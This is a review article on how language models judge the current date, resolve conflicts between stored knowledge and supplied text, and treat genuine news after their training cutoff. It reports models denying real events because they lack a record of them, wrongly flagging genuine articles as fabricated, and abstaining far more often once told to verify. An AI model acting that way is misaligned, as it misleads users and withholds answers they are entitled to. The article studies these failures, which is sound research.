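The last column shows that the lag Cheng's team found in 2024 did not shrink in the next generation of models. Verb tense gives a much later and more accurate year, missing the cutoff year by ten months on average, compared with 2.7 years for the Wikipedia method. Its errors still tend to be early, as the thin-coverage argument predicts. The estimates were one or two years early for eight models, right for four and a year late for one. Single estimates can be far off. When the researchers added a month to the prompt, the estimate for OLMo 2 7B was January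 2029.

For the direct test, van Adrichem and colleagues used ten prompts such as "As of today, what is the year?" on the two OLMo 2 models. Base models don't reliably answer questions, so the researchers gave them sentences to complete, such as "Today, the year is". After the first round of training, the smaller model's answers averaged 2011, with a standard deviation of 15 years, and the larger model's averaged 2016. Both averages were well before the 2023 cutoff.

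Developers then do *supervised fine-tuning*, in which a model learns from example conversations how an assistant should answer. After this step, both OLMo 2 models gave 2023 every time, which was the correct year for their cutoff and also the most common year in the example conversations.

To find out which of these mattered, the researchers fine-tuned the smaller model again on altered examples. When they removed every example containing a number of 1000 or more, which included every recent year, the model consistently gave the year as 2021. When they added a fixed number to every year, the year the model gave moved by almost exactly the same amount. After a shift of 200 years, the model gave the year as 2223, but its verb tenses still implied 2022.

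A model's stated year is weak evidence about the rest of its behaviour. In an ordinary fine-tuned model, the stated year and the year implied by its other behaviour usually agree, but only because both happen to be near the cutoff. In OLMo 2 7B, researchers could change the tense of the model's verbs by swapping one small component of its internal state at the position of the year in the prompt. They found no comparable place that controlled its answers to direct questions. Putting a year in the system prompt also changes the stated year far more easily than the verb tense.

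The researchers also asked the OLMo 2 models about 18 things that recur or change hands, such as the latest Winter Olympics and the German chancellorship, wording each question three ways. A model that names Pyeongchang as the latest Winter Olympics is answering as if it were between 2018 and 2021. The base models gave the answer that was current at their cutoff only 4% of the time, gave a real but older answer 81% of the time, and made something up in the rest. The fine-tuned models, which stated the year as 2023 every time, gave the answer that was current at their cutoff in 25% of cases and declined to answer in 54%. Most of their remaining answers were out of date.

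These models are small, and larger ones probably recall more. Still, the result explains how a chatbot can give the right year and then describe the world as it was several years earlier.

### When the newer fact is there but the older one wins

An outdated answer can mean that the model never learned the newer fact, or that it learned both and favours the older one. Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, call the latter *Parametric Temporal Conflict*. Take the question "Who is the head of government of Germany?", with Angela Merkel as the older answer and Olaf Scholz, who replaced her in December 2021, as the newer one. A model has this conflict if both of the following hold:

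*P*(Merkel | question) > *P*(Scholz | question)

*P*(Scholz | question with date) ≫ *P*(Merkel | question with date)

Here *P* is the probability the model gives to an answer. The dated question might be "As of 2023, who was the head of government of Germany?" The model has to prefer Merkel when the question has no date and strongly prefer Scholz when it does.

The second condition alone doesn't prove that the model learned about Scholz, since the model could give both names very low probabilities, with Scholz's slightly higher. The researchers therefore also require the newer name to have an average log-probability of at least −3 per token (a word or part of one) under the dated question. This is a probability of about 5% per token. If the newer name falls below this, they treat the model as not having learned of the change and leave the case out.

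Hossain and colleagues built their test from 8,746 real changes of office between 2010 and 2024, covering heads of state and government, chief executives, chairpersons and head coaches. The filter kept 28% of the cases for the smallest model and 66% for Llama 3.1 8B. Among the cases it kept, the rates of conflict were:

- 0.041 for Qwen 2.5 1.5B
- 0.071 for Qwen 2.5 7B
- 0.085 for Mistral 7B
- 0.103 for Llama 3.1 8B

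Changing the filter's threshold to −2.5 or −3.5 did not change the models' order. Heads of state produced the most conflicts, and for the three larger models the conflicts peaked among changes in 2020 and 2021. This fits the thin-coverage explanation, because training text covers older changes thoroughly and may miss the newest ones. For changes in between, it contains both names but has more text about the old one.

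The rates are low compared with how often the models preferred an outdated name. Every model favoured the older name in just over half of the cases, but Llama met the full definition in only 596, about one in eight of those where it favoured the older name. In the others, the newer name failed the filter or adding the date didn't clearly change Llama's preference. In many of them, Llama probably didn't know about the change.

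The researchers then used *activation patching* to find which layers of the model can change its choice between the names. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, and each layer produces numbers called activations. The researchers ran the model on the dated question and saved one layer's activations at the question's last token. They then ran it on the undated question and replaced the activations in the same place with the saved ones. At the most effective layer, this switched the preferred answer to the newer name in 72% to 85% of conflict cases, depending on the model. Neighbouring layers, mostly in the upper part of the stack, worked nearly as well.

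This confirms that the model can produce the newer name without retraining. It's weaker evidence about where the preference for the old name comes from, because Llama's most effective layer was its last, where the activations from the dated question may already contain the new answer. In a stricter test, adding the same fixed adjustment to the activations for each type of office recovered the newer name in 29% to 62% of cases. Random adjustments of the same size recovered it in 18% to 31%, so the direction of the adjustment matters, but random disturbance alone accounts for a good part of the effect.

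These figures come from comparing the probabilities the models gave to two names supplied by the researchers. When the models wrote freely, none of the researchers' methods consistently produced the newer name. The researchers also chose cases in which an office had changed hands, so the rates don't measure how often ordinary users get an outdated answer.

### How LLMLagBench finds a cutoff

Measuring perplexity or activations requires access to a model's internals, which most companies don't give. For *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) needed only a model's answers. They selected 1,713 questions about news from 2021 to 2025, around seven a week, and left out scheduled events and other things a model could predict. One of their example questions is who was shot outside a New York hotel on 4 December 2024. They instructed each model to write "I don't know" rather than speculate.

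A second model scored each answer from 0 to 2 for agreement with the correct one. The researchers ordered the scores by event date and used an algorithm to find where the average changed abruptly. xAI's Grok-4, for example, averaged 1.67 on events before mid-November 2024, after which its accuracy fell sharply. xAI also gives November 2024 as the cutoff.

Some models' scores fall in more than one step. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 until February 2023, 0.93 from then until December 2024, and 0.05 afterwards. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that steps like these reflect separate phases of training. That explanation is doubtful for the first drop, because the scores of at least a dozen models from nine developers fall in the same month, and the companies are unlikely to have shared a training schedule. Harder questions or a change in the available web text around February 2023 would explain it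 better.

When asked for their own cutoffs, 21 of the 35 models in the comparison gave a date earlier than the last drop in their accuracy, and nine gave a later one. Grok-4 placed its cutoff in late 2023, about a year too early. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b gave September 2021, two years before its accuracy fell and almost three years before the cutoff OpenAI states. September 2021 was also the cutoff of an early version of ChatGPT, so gpt-oss may have been repeating what people wrote about that model.

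The models differed widely in how often they declined to answer questions about later events. After the last drop, Google's small Gemma 3 4B declined only 13% of the questions, compared with 32% for gpt-oss-120b, 46% for the larger Gemma 3 27B, 77% for Grok-4, 95% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 99% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures don't describe today's best models.

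### What post-training changes

*Post-training* covers everything a developer does after the first long round of training, including supervised fine-tuning. By then, the model has already learned from the old pages and the thin coverage. But post-training still strongly affects which year the model states and what it does when it doesn't know something.

The OLMo 2 base models never declined a question about recent facts, and after fine-tuning they declined more than half. Pęzik and colleagues describe a similar contrast between two related chatbots. Mistral Small 3.2 attempted only 15 of the questions about 2025 and got them all wrong. A Polish model made by training it further earned full marks on 20 of 252 questions about events after its cutoff, some through guessing or scoring errors, and most of its other answers scored zero. The Polish model's additional training was of several kinds,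 so post-training may not account for the whole difference. But such a large difference between closely related models suggests that abstention is not a direct result of what a model knows.

Training a model to abstain also doesn't give it the right date. Gemini 2.5 Flash had one of the highest refusal rates in LLMLagBench, yet the Gemini 2.5 model in the April 2025 case got the year wrong while working on a script. The benchmark's instructions included "I don't know" as an option, but the script had no such instruction and no one had asked the model about the date.

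### From a wrong year to a denial

None of these experiments measured denial directly. The OLMo 2 models and the models in Hossain's study had no report of a new event to accept or reject, so their errors were stale answers, inventions or preferences for an older name. LLMLagBench comes closer, because some of its questions imply that an event happened. Pęzik and colleagues give the example of a model that, when asked on what date George Foreman died, answers that the boxer is still alive as of 2025. He had died that March. This is a denial like ChatGPT's answer about Maduro, but the scoring doesn't separate it from a wrong date, and the researchers mention it only because their scoring model might mark it as correct. The benchmark therefore reports a refusal rate for each model but no denial rate.

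A model that has the year wrong could still deny real events. If it takes the present to be 2024, an article dated 2026 seems to describe the future, so the model could dismiss the date as a misprint, or the article as fiction or a hoax. Some models even treat dates before their own cutoffs as being in the future. Van Adrichem and colleagues cite Simon Willison's report that Google's image model Nano Banana placed December 2024 in the future, although Google gave its cutoff as June 2025.

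But a model can deny an event without getting the year wrong. ChatGPT, for example, argued that Maduro had not been captured because there was no record of it, and that reasoning fails whatever year the model assumes it is. Conversely, a model that would say it was 2023 if asked can still summarise an article from 2026 without objecting. In another of the Stanford tests, the OLMo 2 models had to continue phrases such as "During the Summer Olympics in Los Angeles, there", about the 2028 Games. They mostly used the past tense, although the Games were years after their cutoff. To find out how much a wrong year contributes to denial, researchers would have to show a model the same true report many times, change only the year it assumes it is, and count the rejections.

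## Do tests built on false answers show how models treat real updates?

Since 2021, researchers have run many experiments in which they give a model a text that contradicts its stored knowledge and record which of the two it follows. In most of them, the researchers take a fact the model knows, write a passage that supports a false answer, and ask about the fact again. This is an easy way to create a knowledge conflict, but the model is right to reject such a passage, unlike ChatGPT when it rejected the reports about Maduro.

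### How the standard test works

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) set out the usual procedure in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*. One of their questions asks whom the United States fought in the First World War, with a passage saying that it declared war on Germany in April 1917. They first check that the model answers "Germany". Software then replaces every mention of Germany in the passage with another name of the same type, such as Taiwan, and the model gets the same question with the altered passage. If it still answers "Germany", it has relied on stored knowledge, and if it answers "Taiwan", it has followed the passage.

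Replacing the correct answer in a text with a false one is called *counterfactual substitution*. The usual score is the *memorization ratio*:

*M* = *p*ₒ / (*p*ₒ + *p*ₛ)

Here *p*ₒ is how often the model gives the original answer and *p*ₛ is how often it gives the substitute. If a model answers "Germany" 20 times in 100, "Taiwan" 60 times and something else 20 times, its ratio is 20/80, or 25%. The ratio leaves out the other 20 answers, including any "can't tell" responses.

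A real update creates the same kind of conflict. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) gives the example of the men's football World Cup, which Argentina won in 2022 before losing the 2026 final to Spain. A model with a 2025 cutoff has learned that Argentina are the champions. If a user gives it a report of the 2026 final and asks who the champions are, it has to choose between Argentina and Spain.

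| | Stored answer | Answer in the text | Model follows the text | Model keeps its stored answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Substitution** | Germany | Taiwan | Wrong | Right |
| **Genuine update** | Argentina | Spain | Right | Wrong |

A memorization ratio of 25% is therefore a bad result on the substituted items, where the model mostly repeated falsehoods, and a fairly good one on the updates. Reporting overall accuracy on a mix of the two doesn't help either, because on an even mix, a model that follows every text and one that ignores every text both get half the answers right.

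Longpre and colleagues counted "Taiwan" as the ideal answer because they were studying systems that look up a document and report its contents. They wanted those systems to cope with facts that change after training, and they used the altered passage to stand in for such a change. That works only if models treat "Taiwan" the way they would treat "Spain". They might not, because the lack of any record in the training data is strong evidence against a declaration of war on Taiwan in 1917, but not against a football result from after the cutoff.

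### From swapped names to fluent false passages

Longpre and colleagues trained small question-answering models on either Natural Questions or NewsQA, then tested them on passages that replaced the original answer with a false one. The models trained on Natural Questions rarely gave the substitute answer more than half the time. They kept the original answer in up to 20% of cases, while the models trained on NewsQA did so in up to 75%. Larger models kept the original answer more often. Models were most likely to keep an answer they had seen in training on the same or similar questions, so these results may not show how a chatbot treats today's news.

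The researchers also trained models on altered passages with the false answer marked as correct. This almost eliminated the reliance on memory and improved scores on unfamiliar questions by 4% to 7%. But the training rewards a model for believing whatever passage it gets, so it could well make the model accept false passages more often. The improved scores don't measure that effect, because those questions came with genuine passages.

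Swapping names also leaves clues to the original answer. If software changes "Washington D.C." to "London" in a sentence about the American capital and its Washington Monument, the rest of the sentence still points to Washington. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, suspected that models were rejecting such text more for its incoherence than for the claim it made. So they had ChatGPT write whole passages supporting a different answer. One passage names Néma, a town in Mauritania, as the capital of the Kingdom of France and cites the French government's website.

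The apparent stubbornness mostly disappeared when the passages were fluent. On a set of questions about people, places and works, ChatGPT kept its stored answer 3.7% of the time when all the evidence contradicted it, and GPT-4 did so 8.9% of the time. These percentages, called memorization ratios, exclude cases where the models chose "Uncertain". With one passage supporting the stored answer and one contradicting it, the ratios rose to 43.0% and 65.4%.

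So a model's apparent resistance depends heavily on how well the false text is written. Xie and colleagues also instructed the models to answer from the evidence, so a model that answered "Néma" may have been following that instruction without accepting that Néma is the capital of France.

Some of their passages were true, because the researchers built each one to contradict the model's own answer, whether that answer was right or wrong. When a model named the wrong producer of the film *The Cardinal*, the opposing passage named the right one, Otto Preminger. Another example started from the answer that Demis Hassabis was chief scientist of Google DeepMind and replaced him with Jeff Dean. Google had announced in April 2023, a month before the paper appeared, that Dean would be chief scientist for both Google DeepMind and Google Research. A model that accepted this supposedly false answer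 would have been correctly accepting a real update.

### Are ConflictBank's temporal conflicts real changes?

*CONFLICTBANK* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) applied the same approach on a much larger scale, with about 7.5 million claims and supporting passages. It divided knowledge conflicts by cause. *Misinformation conflicts* come from false reports, *temporal conflicts* from facts that have changed, and *semantic conflicts* from words or names with more than one meaning. The distinction is useful because a model should accept a changed fact but reject a fake story.

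The changes in the temporal items, however, are invented. The researchers start with a fact from Wikidata, a public database, such as Elon Musk being the chief executive of Tesla. For a misinformation item, software replaces Tesla with another company. For a temporal item, it does the same and adds a future period, which produces the claim that Musk is the chief executive of Google in 2035. For a semantic item, it adds a description that turns the subject into a different person with the same name. Meta's Llama 3 70B then writes a supporting passage in the style of an encyclopedia, a book or a news report.

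Su and colleagues chose future dates so that no model could have learned the answer in training. But nobody in 2024 could know who would run Google in 2035, so a passage that reports this as fact is invented. It also doesn't conflict with the original fact, because Musk could run Tesla now and Google in 2035. Because the researchers use the same question for every version of a passage, a model that answers "Tesla" may have interpreted the date correctly but still be scored as relying on memory.

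The models kept their stored answers less often on temporal items than on misinformation items. But the claims in both were invented, so this difference doesn't show that models accept real changes over time more readily than fake news.

### Counting both errors

*ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) measured both errors by testing cases in which only the passage was right and cases in which only the model was right. Its 1,294 questions cover drug doses, sports records, news, dates, names and places.

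When the passage was right and the model's own answer was wrong, GPT-4o gave the passage's answer 90.3% of the time and Claude 3 Opus 90.1%. When the passage was wrong and the model's own answer was right, GPT-4o switched to the false answer in 60.8% of cases, about twice as often as Opus (31.3%). Measuring only how often the models accepted true passages would have missed this difference.

The models also followed false passages less as the errors became more extreme. For one drug with a correct maximum daily dose of 30 mg, GPT-4o accepted an altered dose of 45 mg but not one of 300 mg. How often a model accepts falsehoods in these tests therefore depends on how plausible the researchers make them.

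*ClashEval* still provides little evidence about how models treat real updates. Most of its true passages give obscure facts the model never learned, such as the year of a census in an Iranian village, and few describe something that has changed.

### What happened with real documents

The most thorough test with real documents is *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents* by Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues (2024). They reversed the usual arrangement, so that the model was always wrong and the document always right. For each question, they:

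1. asked the model without any document and saved its answer;
2. discarded the question if the answer was correct, or if the document didn't contradict it;
3. asked again with a real document that contained the correct answer.

In one question, a model has to name the disease Nikola Tesla contracted in 1873. If it answers "malaria", the researchers then give it a biographical passage in which the disease is cholera. If its new answer is "cholera", they count a correct update. They count a repeat of "malaria" as retaining the old answer, and any other wrong answer as an incorrect update.

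They drew questions and documents from six existing collections (Natural Questions, SQuAD, NewsQA, TriviaQA, SearchQA and HotpotQA) and tested five models. Each range below runs from the lowest to the highest result across the six collections.

| Model | Retained its old answer | Updated correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.4–3.4% | 61.5–90.3% |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.2–4.1% | 65.3–93.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.1–3.3% | 59.9–85.3% |
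| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.1–6.2% | 69.5–88.9% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.1–12.0% | 67.1–95.5% |

Retention was far rarer than in the 2021 experiments. Careful scoring explains part of the difference. When Kortukov and colleagues skipped their filters and required answers to match word for word, one model's retention rates rose to between 2.1% and 9.2%, because many of the answers marked wrong were already right and didn't need to change.

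Roughly a fifth of the answers were incorrect updates, but many of these weren't real failures. The researchers checked 100 of Mixtral's incorrect updates by hand. In 42, the answer had the wrong format, and 23 were correct answers that the answer key missed because it was too narrow or mistaken. In five, Mixtral mistakenly abstained, claiming that the document didn't contain the answer. The main results don't separate these abstentions from misreadings.

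Kortukov and colleagues conclude that models ignoring conflicting documents is not a significant practical problem. This conclusion is reasonable for a system that looks up facts in trusted documents, but it doesn't apply to denials of recent events. Tesla fell ill in 1873, long before any model's cutoff, so a model that answered "malaria" was mistaken rather than out of date. For four of the six collections, the prompts also told the models to extract a short answer from the context, so they had little opportunity to call the document a hoax. Since every document was true, a model that believed everything it read would have made no errors.

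Each question also depended on a single fact. *BlindToChange* (2026) describes a later experiment, TRACK, in which models had to reason through several steps with updated facts in their context. Models could do worse when given a correct fact than when given nothing, and the harm grew with the number of conflicts in one chain of reasoning.

### When the document mentions the old answer

Kortukov and colleagues then examined the cases where models had kept their old answers. In one example, the question was who the main performer was at the Super Bowl 50 halftime show. The model originally answered Beyoncé. According to the document, Coldplay headlined the show with Beyoncé as a guest, but the model still answered Beyoncé.

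Among the cases where Llama 2 7B kept its old answer, 32% to 88% had that answer in the document, depending on the collection, compared with 5% to 28% of all cases. Having the old answer in the document made the model 4 to 11 percentage points more likely to keep it, and made GPT-3.5 up to 21 points more likely to do so. The researchers call this *parametric bias*.

The researchers tested the explanation by editing the documents. Removing the old answer reduced retention slightly, while adding it increased retention by more, even though they put it after the document and labelled it "Unrelated text". On Natural Questions, adding it raised Llama 2 7B's retention rate from 1.4% to 12.5%. Fine-tuning the model on each collection weakened the effect but didn't remove it.

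This matters for news because a report of a change usually names what it replaced. An article about Leo XIV's election is very likely to mention Francis. Kortukov and colleagues checked how often models' own answers appear in such text using FreshQA, a regularly revised set of questions whose answers change. The models' answers appeared on 23% to 33% of the web pages that contained the current answers, and about half of those model answers were wrong. Counterfactual substitution can't detect the problem because it deletes every mention of the old answer from the passage.

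### Datasets drawn from real changes and disputes

Several groups have collected facts that really changed. *MQuAKE* (2023) compares copies of Wikidata from April 2021 and April 2023. Most of the differences were changes in how the database classified things, such as relabelling an encyclopedia as a written work. So to find changes in the world, the researchers had to pick out six kinds of fact by hand, including who heads a government.

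*AKEW* (Wu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a larger set called WikiUpdate, which pairs each of a selection of Wikidata facts that had changed since April 2021 with a summary from Wikipedia. In one item, Rishi Sunak replaces Boris Johnson as Britain's head of government. WikiUpdate was built to test *knowledge editing*, methods for inserting a new fact into a model without retraining it from scratch. Most of these methods alter the model's parameters, so their success rates don't show whether the model would have believed a news report.

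One of the methods puts the text in the model's context. With that method, Mistral 7B gave the new answer for 92% of the real updates and 75% of the invented facts in a companion dataset. The much older GPT-2 XL gave it for 56% of the real updates and 73% of the invented facts, so Mistral 7B's result is weak evidence that models can tell the two apart. The two datasets contain different questions, and Wikipedia's editors wrote the real passages while ChatGPT wrote the invented ones. Either difference could explain the results. Mistral 7B also came out in 2023, a year after Sunak took office, so its training data may already have covered his appointment.

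*DYNAMICQA* (Marjanović, Yu and colleagues, 2024) tested whether changeable facts are easier to update than fixed ones. It classed a fact as temporal if Wikidata's editors had changed it more than once, and as static if they never had. Each question came with a real Wikipedia snippet and a version of that snippet with a substituted answer. Llama 2 switched to the answer in the text in 78% of cases for static facts but only 61% for temporal ones, and Mistral and Qwen2 showed similar gaps.

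A sensible reader would do the opposite, because a claim that an office has a new holder deserves less suspicion than a claim that someone's birthplace has changed. But the evidence is weaker than it looks, because the published rates combine the real and altered snippets and so don't show whether the models resisted true changes or false ones. The number of edits to an entry is also only a rough guide to how often the fact itself changes, since editors revise entries to correct mistakes too.

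*WikiContradict* (Hou, Pascale and colleagues, 2024) uses 253 questions on which real Wikipedia passages contradict each other, such as whether two or three monks know the recipe for the liqueur Chartreuse. The correct response is to report both answers and say that they conflict. When five models received both passages, they did this in only 2% to 10% of cases, and usually gave one answer as if it were settled. When told to watch for contradictions, the best model responded correctly in 44% of cases. The test measures whether a model can report conflicting evidence without choosing a side, which a cautious reply to surprising news often requires. It can't measure whether a model accepts change, because neither passage is an update of the other.

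### How much the wording matters

All these experiments assume that a model has a fairly stable tendency to trust its memory or its context. Fouilhé and colleagues tested that assumption on 31 models from four families. In their main test, each short prompt contained a false statement, such as that the capital of Poland is London, followed by a question about the country's capital. They covered 218 countries and added smaller sets of questions about subjects such as athletes, authors and companies.

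Larger models generally relied more on memory, but the prompt's wording could matter far more than size. Changing only how the prompt asked for the answer, such as from a plain question to a sentence beginning "Of course", shifted one model's use of memorized answers by up to 95 percentage points. Post-training had no consistent effect. It reduced reliance on memory by about 13 points in the Qwen3 models but raised it by about 21 points in the standard chat versions of Ministral 3.

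A low rate of memorized answers is also ambiguous, because a model may have followed the context or may never have learned the answer. In tests by Fouilhé and colleagues, the smaller models almost never gave a book's real author when the prompt named a false one, but they couldn't name the author without the false statement either. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) raises the same objection to the memorization ratio.

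The World Cup example comes from this paper's introduction, where it illustrates why models should sometimes prefer the context. The experiments use only false statements, so they don't measure how models respond to news of a real final. They do give a strong reason to distrust any result based on a single wording.

### Tests that use events after the cutoff

Two datasets from November 2026 come closer to testing real updates. *ViAdminShift* (Phan and Nguyen, 2026) covers one large, well-documented change. On 1 July 2025, Vietnam reduced its 63 provinces to 34, abolished all of its districts, and replaced about 10,000 local units with 3,321. Official tables give the correct new province and ward for old addresses. The dataset stores the old answer for most of the changed items, so researchers can tell outdated answers from other mistakes. It also includes units that the reform left alone,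 which a model will get wrong if it assumes everything has changed.

The supporting passages were all true when written, and many are earlier and later versions of the same Wikipedia article. Given old and new passages together, small models without knowledge of the reform gave outdated answers 14% to 30% of the time, compared with 0% to 5% for five models with that knowledge. Those five also differed from the small models in size or developer, so knowledge of the reform may not explain the whole gap. The test didn't include an invented reform, so it can't show whether a model that accepts the new map would also accept a fake one.

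Phan and Nguyen's survey of similar datasets includes WikiRecentChanges, which pairs about 2,400 facts that changed in 2025 with about as many that stayed the same. This dataset has the same gap in testing whether models accept false claims, and a language model wrote its passages.

*FutureBench* (Lai and Huang, 2026) tests both errors on recent events. It contains 3,629 questions about dated news events, each with three passages of similar length written by Google's Gemini 3 Flash. One passage supports the correct answer, one supports a false answer, and one leaves the question open. About half of the events came before the models' cutoffs and half after. The models first answered without a passage. They were right about the later events at most 10% of the time, which confirms that they had little stored knowledge of those events.

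The standard instructions warned the models that a passage might be wrong and allowed them to reply that they couldn't answer. These are the results in percent:

| Model | Before cutoff: correct answer from true passage | Before cutoff: false answer from false passage | After cutoff: correct answer from true passage | After cutoff: false answer from false passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.4 | 79.9 | 82.7 | 93.4 |
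| Llama 4 Maverick | 82.9 | 80.8 | 82.0 | 88.8 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 84.2 | 82.1 | 86.6 | 94.1 |
| GPT-5.1 | 92.3 | 42.7 | 86.9 | 92.0 |
| o4-mini | 85.8 | 33.9 | 86.2 | 80.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | not tested | not tested | 71.6 | 71.6 |

Subtracting the rate for false passages from the rate for true ones gives a simple measure of how well a model tells them apart. For GPT-5.1, the difference is about 50 points for events before the cutoff and −5 for events after it. Training gave the model information to check older claims against, but none for the newer ones. The slightly negative figure probably comes from how Gemini wrote the passages or how the researchers scored the answers, since being false should not in itself make an answer more likely to be favored by a model.

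These models seem gullible, but that is compatible with the apparent stubbornness of the chatbots that denied Maduro's capture. Lai and Huang's questions assume that the event happened and ask for a detail, such as whom a president nominated. Their false passages get the detail wrong but never invent the event. A model that would readily repeat the wrong nominee could still deny that a president had been captured. The required answers were also only a few words long, which left no room to call a passage a hoax, and the passages named no source for a model to weigh.

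When Claude 3.7 Sonnet was told to verify the passage first, it repeated fewer false answers about events after its cutoff, 60.9% instead of 71.6%. The researchers scored abstention separately, and their results show that the model mostly replaced false answers with abstentions. Of the 247 answers that stopped being false, 243 became abstentions and only four became correct. The model also abstained on 290 true passages that it had previously answered correctly, so it had become more reluctant to answer, with little sign that it was better at recognising falsehoods.

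### What a valid test needs

The main datasets differ in which kinds of change they contain and whether the events come after the models' cutoffs.

| Dataset or experiment | True changes | Invented changes | Events after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longpre and colleagues | No | Yes | No |
| Su and colleagues | No | Yes | Only imaginary ones |
| Kortukov and colleagues | True corrections, mostly of old facts | No | Not by design |
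| Wu and colleagues, WikiUpdate | Yes | In separate, unmatched datasets | For some models |
| Marjanović and colleagues | Not separated from other facts | Yes | Not by design |
| Phan and Nguyen | Yes | No | For some models |
| Lai and Huang | True details of real events | False details of the same events | Yes, in half the questions |

To measure how models treat real news, researchers need to pair true changes with invented ones and present both in the same form. For example, they could pair an article about the election of Leo XIV with one about the invented election of Paul VII, matching the length, style, date and apparent publisher. If journalists write all the true articles and a language model writes all the false ones, the model being tested could do well by recognising the style. The invented events also have to be about as plausible as the real ones. A model that rejects a war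 with Taiwan in 1917 may still accept a false papal election, so a test full of absurd claims would make it look more careful than it is.

The events must come after the cutoff of each model tested. One fixed date won't work, because models have different cutoffs and developers' stated dates can be wrong. Asking each question without an article, as Lai and Huang did, identifies the events a model learned about in training. Researchers also have to keep adding new events, because within a year or two new models will have been trained on text that covers the true events but not the invented ones, which makes the test much easier.

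Researchers should count acceptance, rejection, abstention and stale answers separately for both kinds of article. They have to let models reply in their own words to capture denials, and they should ask in several ways, because Fouilhé and colleagues found that a change of wording can reverse the result. Some questions should leave open whether the event happened. For example, "Is this report accurate?" lets a model reject a true article, whereas "What name did the new pope take?" reveals that there is a new pope.

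## Does resistance to misinformation make models reject real news?

In fact-checking tests, where models judge whether reports are accurate, some models reject a lot of genuine news. One suspected cause is the effort to make models harder to fool. The automated reply to Coleman's complaint about Copilot offered a similar explanation, that safety filters might treat some political claims as misinformation. Experiments show that warnings and training can make a model doubt true reports along with false ones, but none of them shows that this caused the denials by ChatGPT or Copilot.

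### How often models reject true reports

Yang, Dai and colleagues (2025) collected about 6,000 claims for *RealFactBench*, many from fact-checking websites such as Snopes and PolitiFact. They asked models to label each claim "true", "false" or "unknown", and to use "unknown" only if there was no evidence either way. To see the effect of training cutoffs, they compared claims from before 2024 with claims from 2025.

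GPT-4o's score fell from 70.07% on the older claims to 48.74% on the newer ones. The paper's text calls this score accuracy, but its results table calls it macro F1. The F1 score for the label "true" combines the share of true claims that the model labelled "true" with the share of its "true" labels that were right. Macro F1 averages the F1 scores for "true" and "false". GPT-4o's share of "unknown" answers rose from 7.53% to 29.00%. Its Matthews correlation coefficient fell from 0.405 to −0.022, where 1 means perfect verdicts and about 0 means guessing.

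GPT-4o therefore abstained far more often on the newer claims, and its verdicts were about as informative as guesses. The paper doesn't report how many true claims it called false or false claims it called true. The correlation doesn't show this either, because a model that leans heavily towards "false" and one that leans heavily towards "true" can both score zero. Subtracting the rise in abstention from the fall in F1 wouldn't work, since the two are on different scales. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better. Its score fell from 72.91% to 64.36%, and its "unknown" answers rose only from 5.59% to 9.00%.

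Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *One Fabrication Is Enough*, measured the two errors separately in five recent models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5, using genuine news from 2026 that the models could not have known. They first asked each model about 20 dated events from that year, and every model answered "unknown" every time.

When the researchers asked whether a passage was fabricated, the models classified 92% to 100% of invented articles as fabricated, but also 20% to 68% of genuine ones, with a pooled rate of 46% for genuine news. If 10 of 1,000 incoming articles are invented, a model that catches all 10 and wrongly flags 46% of the rest will flag about 455 genuine articles, so about 98% of the articles it flags will be genuine.

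The invented articles named no real journalist or outlet, which could have made them easier to spot. Asking whether a passage is fabricated may also make models more suspicious, so they might reject genuine news less often when nobody asks. But some systems do ask a model this question to filter search results. When Zhang and Stadie combined such a filter with another safeguard, their forecasting system discarded 39% of the genuine news it had retrieved.

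### Celebrity news

Models are more likely to judge some kinds of true stories fake than others. Lai (2026), in *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?*, gave four models real articles from GossipCop, a collection of mostly celebrity news. The articles were 1,421 entertainment stories and 379 hard-news stories about subjects such as court cases and official investigations. The models saw only the text, couldn't search, and had to answer "real" or "fake".

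| Model | Real entertainment news called fake | Real hard news called fake |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 20.9% | 12.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 17.5% | 7.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.5% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.0% | 0.8% |

Rates of false rejection differed widely between models, so a high rate isn't inevitable. But the table covers only real articles, so it can't show whether Claude and Gemini were better at telling real news from fake. Some models may also have recognised the stories from their training data, since the articles are years old (one covers Prince Harry's wedding to Meghan Markle).

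Lai tested whether the gossipy style was to blame by having DeepSeek rewrite 50 of the real entertainment articles as hard news. DeepSeek labeled five of the originals and five of the rewrites fake, though not the same five. GPT-5.2 labeled 11 of the originals and 16 of the rewrites fake. Style alone therefore doesn't seem to explain why the models rejected real articles, but the rewriting also shortened the articles by about 40%, and the missing detail may have made them less convincing.

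Lai also read the reasons the models gave in 85 of the false rejections. In 29 cases the model treated a claim about someone's private life as impossible to verify, in 21 it distrusted entertainment journalism in general, and in 6 it did both. In the remaining 29 it did neither. Rejecting a claim as false because it can't be verified is the same mistake as denying an event because there is no record of it, and here the models made it about events from well before their cutoffs.

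Three of four changes to the instructions didn't reliably help: reminding the models that celebrity news is often verifiable, telling them to focus on specific claims, and doing both at once. The fourth, telling the model that it was a fact-checker with expertise in entertainment journalism, worked better for DeepSeek. When Lai repeated the original instructions for 249 real articles that DeepSeek had called fake, it reversed 94 of its verdicts. Of the 155 articles it still called fake, it accepted 77 under the new instructions. Some of those 77 reversals may be chance, since verdicts also changed when the instructions stayed the same. For GPT-5.2, the fact-checker role corrected only 3 of 33 false rejections in a small trial and turned 7 correct verdicts into wrong ones.

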